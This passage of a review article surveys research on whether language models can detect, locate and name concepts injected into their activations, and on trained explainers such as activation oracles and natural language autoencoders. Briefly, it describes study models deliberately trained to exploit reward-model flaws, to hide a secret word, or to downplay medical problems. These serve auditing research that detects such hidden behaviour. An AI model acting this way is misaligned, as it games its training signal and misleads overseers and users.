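These rates still overstate detection. When Lederman and Mahowald asked whether a different model had received an injected thought, the model they tested said "yes" at many layers as often as when they asked about itself. Even at a setting where this problem was small, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent trials. It reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so it had some real sensitivity to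 them.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used transcoders to look for the mechanism behind detection in Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of "gate" features that are active by default and support the answer "no". Earlier features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to an injected vector and suppress the gates, which allows the model to report a detection.

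Restoring the strongest gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from a run with an injection into one without produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore help cause detection, but they don't fully account for it. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to general features of text, such as interjections.

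A single "yes" direction can't explain this. If detection only required the injected vector to point far enough along one direction, reversing the vector would always prevent detection. Macar and colleagues injected the difference between pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, once as A − B and once as B − A. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, both versions triggered detection.

Training affects both whether a model detects injections and whether it reports them. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints, detection with almost no false alarms first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the post-trained Gemma, removing the direction involved in refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%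 and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. The unmodified model therefore seems to miss or fail to report many injections it could detect.

Models can also detect changes to their activations that don't represent a concept. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used two kinds of random change. Dropout sets randomly chosen entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a rate of one half, (2, 4, 6, 8) might become (4, 0, 12, 0). Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to every entry. Fornasiere and colleagues applied these changes at every layer while eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, read a sentence.

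When nothing had been changed, no model reported a change more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings at which they could still answer simple questions about the text, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time. The changes did not make them say "yes" to everything; for example, they rarely said "yes" when asked whether an English sentence was in French. Three of the eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, were worse at detecting the changes.

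Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no detection of internal changes in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each change affected one site in the residual stream, one attention head or one latent of a sparse autoencoder. Ferrara compared real changes with sham runs, in which nothing changed. Models gave a real change a higher detection score than a sham with probability 0.5007, counting ties as half, where 0.5 is chance.

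The information was present, however. In the two models that Ferrara probed, linear probes distinguished changed runs from unchanged ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and a model fine-tuned for the task classified all 200 test trials correctly. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident in that answer after a change. The conflict with the noise experiments is smaller than it seems, because those experiments disturbed every layer throughout a sentence and mostly used larger models. Together, the results suggest that detection depends heavily on the model and on the size and type of change.

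### Locating the change

Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was, a test in which a tendency to say "yes" doesn't help. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly up to 88% of the time when the concept was injected at layer 2, although it had shown no real detection in the yes-or-no test. Accuracy fell to the 10% chance level for injections beyond layer 8.

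In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined how three models detect and locate an injected concept. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or injected nothing, and asked the model to answer with the label of the affected token or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own text as evidence.

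Zou and colleagues found a circuit with two parts, both made of attention heads. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports a position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. These router heads attend to the token immediately after the injected one.

To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues started with a run that had no injection. They then copied in the gate heads' outputs from one injected run and the router heads' outputs from a second run, in which the injection was at a different token. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the tokens:

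| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one | Position in the gate run named | Position in the router run named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 2.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 4.9% | 40.1% |

When the models named a position, they usually named the one from the router heads' run. The figures in the first column are inflated, though, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in an earlier stage.

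These gate heads are distinct from the gate features that Macar and colleagues found, which belong to MLP layers. In that study, removing whole attention layers hardly affected detection. The different setups probably explain why attention matters more here. Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's method, in which the injection continues up to and through the reply. In the location task, the injection affects one earlier token, and only attention can carry a signal from there to the answer.

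Locating a change may require very little self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine sentences and compared the model's answer with a linear probe on its activations. They repeated this at several stages in the training of OLMo 3 32B, with injections four times as large as a typical activation:

| Stage of training | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
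| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Random guessing would give the correct location 11.1% of the time. The location was easy to read from the activations long before the model could report it, so the ability that developed later was using this information in an answer. In a separate experiment, even networks with random weights carried some of the signal. A probe on a token after the list located very strong injections 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% with no injection. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at this task doesn't necessarily mean a model has wider access to its own computation.

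The abilities to locate a change and to detect one also develop at different times. Fornasiere and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B did better than chance at identifying which of two sentences they had disturbed, but performed at chance when it saw only one sentence and had to say whether that sentence had been disturbed.

The studies disagree on whether the injected vector has to represent a concept for the model to detect it. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy was below chance with random directions of the same size, while Rubin and colleagues' model located random directions 32.6% of the time at layer 6, compared with 42.8% for concepts. Rubin and colleagues' task was probably easier because they disturbed a whole sentence and gave the model no "none" option.

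### Naming the concept

Naming is the least secure of these results, because injecting a concept directly makes related words more likely. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers supplied the start of Gemma's reply, which said that it had detected a thought, and Gemma could often complete the reply with the right word. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) uses the same method on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, which don't rely only on attention to carry information between tokens. Injecting "lightning" moved that word from 18,967th to first among Mamba-3's predictions. Mamba-3 completed the sentence correctly for 49 of 101 concepts and Nemotron for 93 of 99. But the supplied text already said that the model had detected a thought, so the result shows only that an injection can determine the next word.

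Lederman and Mahowald found that 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If a model detected "volcanoes" by recognising its content, its wrong guesses would probably be related concepts, such as "mountains" or "fire".

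Three further experiments support the view that detecting a concept and naming it are separate. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok." with the name of the concept. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. They also found that wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came as late as 43 words in. They conclude that models notice an irregularity without recognising its content, then guess, and that continuing the injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word.

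This explains the results for later layers better than those for earlier ones. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some information about the concept must have remained in the activations from the prompt.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, also ended their injections before the model produced any text. Macar and colleagues report that detection in that study rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in a transformer. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the stored activations could still distinguish the injected concept from others on a list, but reply that the injection's effects may persist without the model recognising them as effects of an injection.

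The noise experiments are a cleaner test because dropout and Gaussian noise don't steer a model towards any particular subject. Fornasiere and colleagues asked models which of the two they had applied. Most models were inconsistent, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as either one grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards the word "dropout", so the researchers also tried the synonyms "masking" and "jitter". It then identified noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

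What these two models report does seem to depend on a property of the change. But they were only choosing between two labels, and Fornasiere and colleagues don't know how the models connect the disturbance to the right word.

### Introspection or a reaction to something odd?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that none of this establishes introspection in the strong sense, for which they require both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on information that can't be recovered from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations, such as the fact that someone has altered them.

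Some earlier studies failed to show privileged access. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well from the input embeddings.

Injection tests meet that condition by design, so the dispute is about second-order computation. When every trial is either normal or injected, a model can succeed by noticing that its state is unusual, without representing an intervention. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unchanged but uses the prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often classified these trials as injections too. When the models were given a separate answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed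 near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Other studies weaken parts of this objection. Zou and colleagues replaced tokens in their task with the concept words, without an injection, and the models rarely picked out those positions, so an odd word in the text isn't enough to produce a location report. Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" while Claude read an unrelated sentence. When asked, the model could repeat the sentence word for word or name the injected concept, at rates well above chance, so it was not simply confusing the injection with its input.

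This separation of text and thought has limits. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected a concept into a vision-language model that was looking at a picture of the same thing. The model reported seeing the object 87 to 99% of the time but rarely also reported a thought about it. At one layer, 9 to 13% of answers included both, and at a slightly later layer, about 1% did.

The mechanism in Gemma also fits Singh and colleagues' explanation quite well. Evidence from many directions converges on the same gates, as one might expect in a general detector of irregularities. Researchers could test this by measuring the gates' activity on gaslight prompts. If injections suppressed the gates but gaslight prompts did not, the circuit would be more specific than the objection suggests.

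Better accuracy alone wouldn't settle the dispute over introspection. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a vector passes a threshold. It could detect interventions reliably without representing anything about its own states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection under Lindsey's criteria, as long as the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues' objection therefore seems strong against the claim that models monitor their own representations, but much weaker against the claim that some reports depend causally on internal changes.

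### Asking for the parts of a mixture

In these experiments, researchers inject one concept at a time and ask the model for at most one name. A model can answer "bread" by linking the injected direction to a word, without separating that direction into parts. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can name the components of an injected mixture of known concepts, or of a compound with known parts.

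A few experiments come close to testing whether a model can take apart its own internal units. Hahami and colleagues injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, and Llama identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Macar and colleagues injected differences between two concepts but measured only whether the model detected them. They also traced the effect of the "bread" vector through food-related features and more general ones, but they used transcoders to separate those features rather than asking the model to do it. In the J-space work, a model that received a blend of two countries usually settled on one of them, though nobody asked it to list both.

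The simplest test would add the vectors for "bread" and "ocean" at the same tokens and ask what the model detects. Steering could explain the result even if the model named both, because each vector makes its own word more likely. A better test would ask which concept is weaker. Steering favours the stronger one, so a correct answer would require the model to compare the two. The injection should end before the question, and the model should answer with arbitrary labels that are shuffled between trials.

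The total size of the injection also matters. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length of about 1.41. A model might detect this larger disturbance without separating the two concepts. Scaling each vector by 0.71 would bring the total length back to 1, but might make each concept too weak to detect. Naming both concepts could be rare in any case. If a model names each one 20% of the time, independently, it will name both in only 4% of trials.

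The known detection circuit may be unable to tell one concept from two. Suppose a gate's activation is 10 minus the total evidence. The activation is then 4 whether one concept contributes 6 or two concepts contribute 3 each. The gate can signal that something is there, but another mechanism would have to count and name the concepts.

Compound concepts need a more careful test, because a model that receives the direction for "cheesecake" might answer "cheese" and "cake" just from knowing the word. Researchers could instead invent an object in one prompt, describe it as striped and heavy, and record the activation at its made-up name. They would then inject this activation into a new prompt that contains neither the name nor the description, and ask the model about the object's pattern and weight. Changing "heavy" to "light" in the original description should change only the answer about weight.

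A test of whether a model can tell which parts belong together would also have to use recorded activations. Adding separate vectors for "red", "triangle", "blue" and "circle" gives the same sum for a red triangle and a blue circle as for a red circle and a blue triangle, so no model could tell the two pairs apart.

If a model passed these tests, researchers would still need to find the step that separates the parts. They would also need to check that the model could still detect injections and name single concepts with that step disabled.

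## Can a model be trained to describe its own components?

Claude Opus 4.1 had no special training for the injection test and named the injected concept in only about a fifth of trials. Several groups have tried to do better by training a model to describe vectors from inside a network.

Studies that train models to describe their own components use much the same method. A researcher runs a target model on some text and copies one of its activations, or takes the direction of a latent from a sparse autoencoder. The researcher then writes a prompt that contains a placeholder token and a question about what the vector represents, and inserts the vector at the placeholder's position. Training adjusts the answering model, usually a copy of the target, until its answers match the known answers.

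The earlier, untrained method is Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. A researcher inserts an activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets the model complete it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, explain that this needs no training if the same model supplies and reads the activation. If the two models come from different families, a map between their activations must first be learned. The experiment in which Llama 2 7B repeated a whole word from the vector at the word's last token used a similar method.

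### Questions with answers in the text

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer open-ended questions about activations. Their method adds each activation v to the vector h at a placeholder, just after the second layer:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

This gives every inserted vector the same length as the one already there. If h has length 10 and v has length 40, the method adds v/4. The oracle therefore receives the relative sizes of an activation's parts, but not the activation's overall size.

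Nobody has a list of what an activation contains, so the researchers used questions whose answers follow from the text. Some of the roughly one million training examples were questions about the instructions an assistant had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations.

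An oracle trained this way might reconstruct the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. The prompt then gave only a person's name, with no clue to their favourite food or sport. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, while untrained models answered about 5% correctly. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. In another test, the target model had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

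These oracles seem to read some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably, and the evidence for this is much weaker on more ordinary questions. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to read activations was right 64% of the time, the same as the ordinary model given only the text. When the reading model had information that the target lacked, it often used that information to answer.

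Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had another model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the first half's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. These questions made the oracle's answers more specific. Together with three other changes, they raised its score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The researchers still call the capability gains marginal, and further training on narrow tasks never beat simple linear probes.

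### Labels from a sparse autoencoder

A whole activation mixes many properties. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) worked with smaller units, the latents of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The website Neuronpedia already had a short description of each latent. The researchers trained several "explainer" models to produce that description when the latent's direction was inserted in place of a token's embedding.

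They held back 1,550 latents for testing, and a judge model scored how closely each new description matched Neuronpedia's. They also tested the explainers on full activations and on differences between the activations for a pair of similar sentences, neither of which was used in training. These vectors have no standard descriptions, so a simulator model used each new description to predict how strongly the vector would match the activations on various texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, multiplied by 100.

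| Explainer | Held-out latents | Full activations | Differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Description of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

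The trained explainer clearly did better on all three kinds of vector than looking up the most similar latent, which is what a researcher with only a dictionary could do. It has therefore learned more than a list of entries. Its lead over the untrained model was smaller. On full activations, training added only about six points, although the researchers helped the untrained model by trying five vector lengths and keeping its best result.

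Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of interventions. For example, they ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced an activation with one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the text, the new activation and its position, and had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. Qwen3-8B got this completely right 64.0% of the time after training and 5.0% before. A trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1% on the same task.

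Much of this success didn't come from the activation. Qwen3-8B was still right 59.9% of the time when trained without it. The prompt listed the possible answers, and the position of the change gave some information about its effect.

### Privileged access or shared coordinates?

Li, Guo and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. The simplest alternative explanation is that a copy of the target uses the same directions for the same features.

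The two small networks with French and law show why this matters. In the angled network, the activation (3, 4) meant French at strength 5. A reader used to the network with one neuron per feature would take it for French at strength 3 and law at strength 4. However capable the reader was, it would make this mistake until it learned the angled network's coordinates.

The table fits this explanation well. Llama 3 8B has the same architecture as the target and very similar training, and it explained the target's latents as well as the target did. Its activations scored 97% on a measure of how closely they lined up with the target's, while Qwen3-8B's scored 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B is far more capable than either, but its activations have a different length from the target's, so it needs a learned map. When the map started from random numbers, the model scored only 12.6 on full activations. Training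 the map first to line up the two models' activations raised the score to the 33.8 in the table.

A closely related model can explain the target's latents better than the target itself can. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, the trained target scored 43 out of 100 on held-out latents and its instruction-tuned version scored 57. Li, Guo and colleagues accept that activations more similar to the target's predict better explanations. They count close variants of the target as having privileged access too, so privileged access in their sense isn't limited to the model itself.

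Shared coordinates can't explain everything, though. In the experiment with Paris and Rome, Qwen3-8B did better without the activation than Llama did with it. Qwen3-8B also had a large advantage in a test with no inserted vector, in which the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint and the explainer predicted how the answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama.

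These cases suggest a different advantage: a model can predict its own answers using the weights that produce them. Singh and colleagues make this point about earlier work in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Such a model may only be simulating its own processing, which wouldn't require representing its internal states as such. The advantage also has limits. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Song and colleagues in which models predicted their own temperature no better than other models'.

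For descriptions of latents, shared coordinates are therefore the better explanation, but they are still a practical advantage. After training on 1,024 latents per layer, under 1% of the total, the target reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower.

### Planting the answers

Neuronpedia's descriptions can be wrong, but a researcher who changes a model deliberately knows exactly what it ought to report. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses this for models with about 1 billion parameters, which fail at introspection tasks without training. The task is to find which of ten sentences contains an injection, as in the earlier test of Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to give that sentence's number, i, and training minimises

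−log p(i)

A model that guesses assigns the right sentence a probability of 0.1, which gives a loss of 2.3. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to about 0.1. The injection is always at layer 3 in some versions and at a random layer in others. The training includes no questions about how strong an injection is, so the researchers can use such questions to test whether the model has learned anything more general than finding the changed sentence.

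Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to detect and name injected concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of concepts that hadn't appeared in its training and named 71.2%, far more than Claude did without this training. These models can connect an unfamiliar direction to the right word, so their activations must contain the necessary information. But Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task, so high scores after training don't show that the original model had the ability.

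In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues instead fine-tune copies of a model to behave in particular ways, such as downplaying medical problems. They then train one small set of added weights that makes any of the copies report its behaviour. The labels for these behaviours are more certain than descriptions of latents, but they describe what a model does, not the components that make it do so.

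### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without a correct description for each activation. They use two networks, both starting as copies of the target. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and a reconstructor turns that text back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises

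|h − ĥ|²

Since the true content of an activation is unknown, Anthropic counts an explanation as good if the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation from it. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement because choosing words isn't differentiable. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to the smallest reconstruction errors.

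This loss alone wouldn't keep the text readable, since the two networks could invent a code. The researchers began by training both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, after which the networks could reconstruct 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60 to 80%. Shuffling the points in an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

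The reconstructor also lets researchers change one part of an explanation and test the result. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to match, and reconstructed a vector from each version. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" instead.

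The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't name any number. This is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

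A text explanation can also describe things that have no entry in a feature dictionary. In one test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. A sparse autoencoder had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the reason behind them. The verbalizer's explanations often included this reason, and agents that could read them identified it more often.

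That comparison may overstate the verbalizer's ability, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation and its weights already contained knowledge of the flaws. Even if the activation contained only the habit, the verbalizer could have identified the situation from the activation and produced the reason from its own weights.

### Who does the splitting?

None of these methods shows a model splitting its own units while it runs. A researcher chooses a layer and token, copies the vector from there, and inserts it into a new prompt. A fine-tuned copy of the target model then answers, and its answer doesn't enter the target's computation unless a researcher puts it there.

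In the experiments on latents, the model does even less of the splitting. The sparse autoencoder has already divided the activation, and the explainer only names one of the resulting directions. If the autoencoder has merged "red" and "triangle", the explainer learns to label that direction "red triangle". Describing full activations is closer to decomposition because the explainer has to pick out several properties itself, but it still produces a list of words, without a separate vector for each part. The reconstructor does turn text into vectors, but in the experiments with the rabbit and the reward, the researchers had to edit the text and subtract the resulting vectors to get a vector for one change.

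The training results do suggest, however, that the target model has much of the ability to turn a vector into a description before training. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning a small set of added weights worked as well as changing all of them, and the untrained model already did fairly well on full activations. Training may mainly teach the model when and how to use this ability.

A trained explainer has some advantages over a dictionary: it can describe unfamiliar vectors, answer specific questions and write phrases that relate concepts to one another. In principle, it might also read a curve, such as one representing temperature, without dividing it into separate latents. But a dictionary gives each part a direction and a strength, so anyone can add the parts up and see what is missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular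 claim by their verbalizer. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a similar system for explaining what several layers compute, but this work is still at an early stage.

### Detecting invented parts

Trained explainers often invent details. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles gave answers too vague to check, and confident but false answers when asked for more detail. In natural language autoencoders, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. One explanation of a text on Korean history got the subject right but named a historical source that the text didn't mention.

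Asking the same question repeatedly can catch some invented answers. Bauer and colleagues tried this on the secret-word task, where an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. They took ten answers to each question and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. The filter kept correct answers for about 18% of all cases, so it removed more than half of the correct answers along with most of the wrong ones.

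Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Another check is to delete a claim and see how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

Repetition can't catch an error that the explainer has learned, because the explainer will make the same mistake every time. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that their judge had given the lowest score. Neuronpedia's label was at fault in about 44 cases, and the explainer was clearly at fault in only about 28. For example, one latent responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its label described technical terms, but the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons. Training on many examples can average out scattered labeling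 mistakes like this one, but not systematic ones, such as labels that ignore the gaps caused by absorption. If the explainer learned from the same kind of labels, its agreement with a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that its descriptions are correct.

A stronger check would adapt the mixture test suggested for injections. Researchers could add together the vectors for "bread", "ocean" and "anger", taken from ordinary prompts rather than a dictionary, insert the sum, and ask the explainer to list everything it finds. They could then check the list for invented or missing items, remove "ocean" from the mixture and ask again. If only "ocean" disappeared from the list, the explainer would be responding to that part. If "beach" took its place, or "bread" disappeared as well, the explainer would be describing the mixture as a whole rather than separating it into parts.
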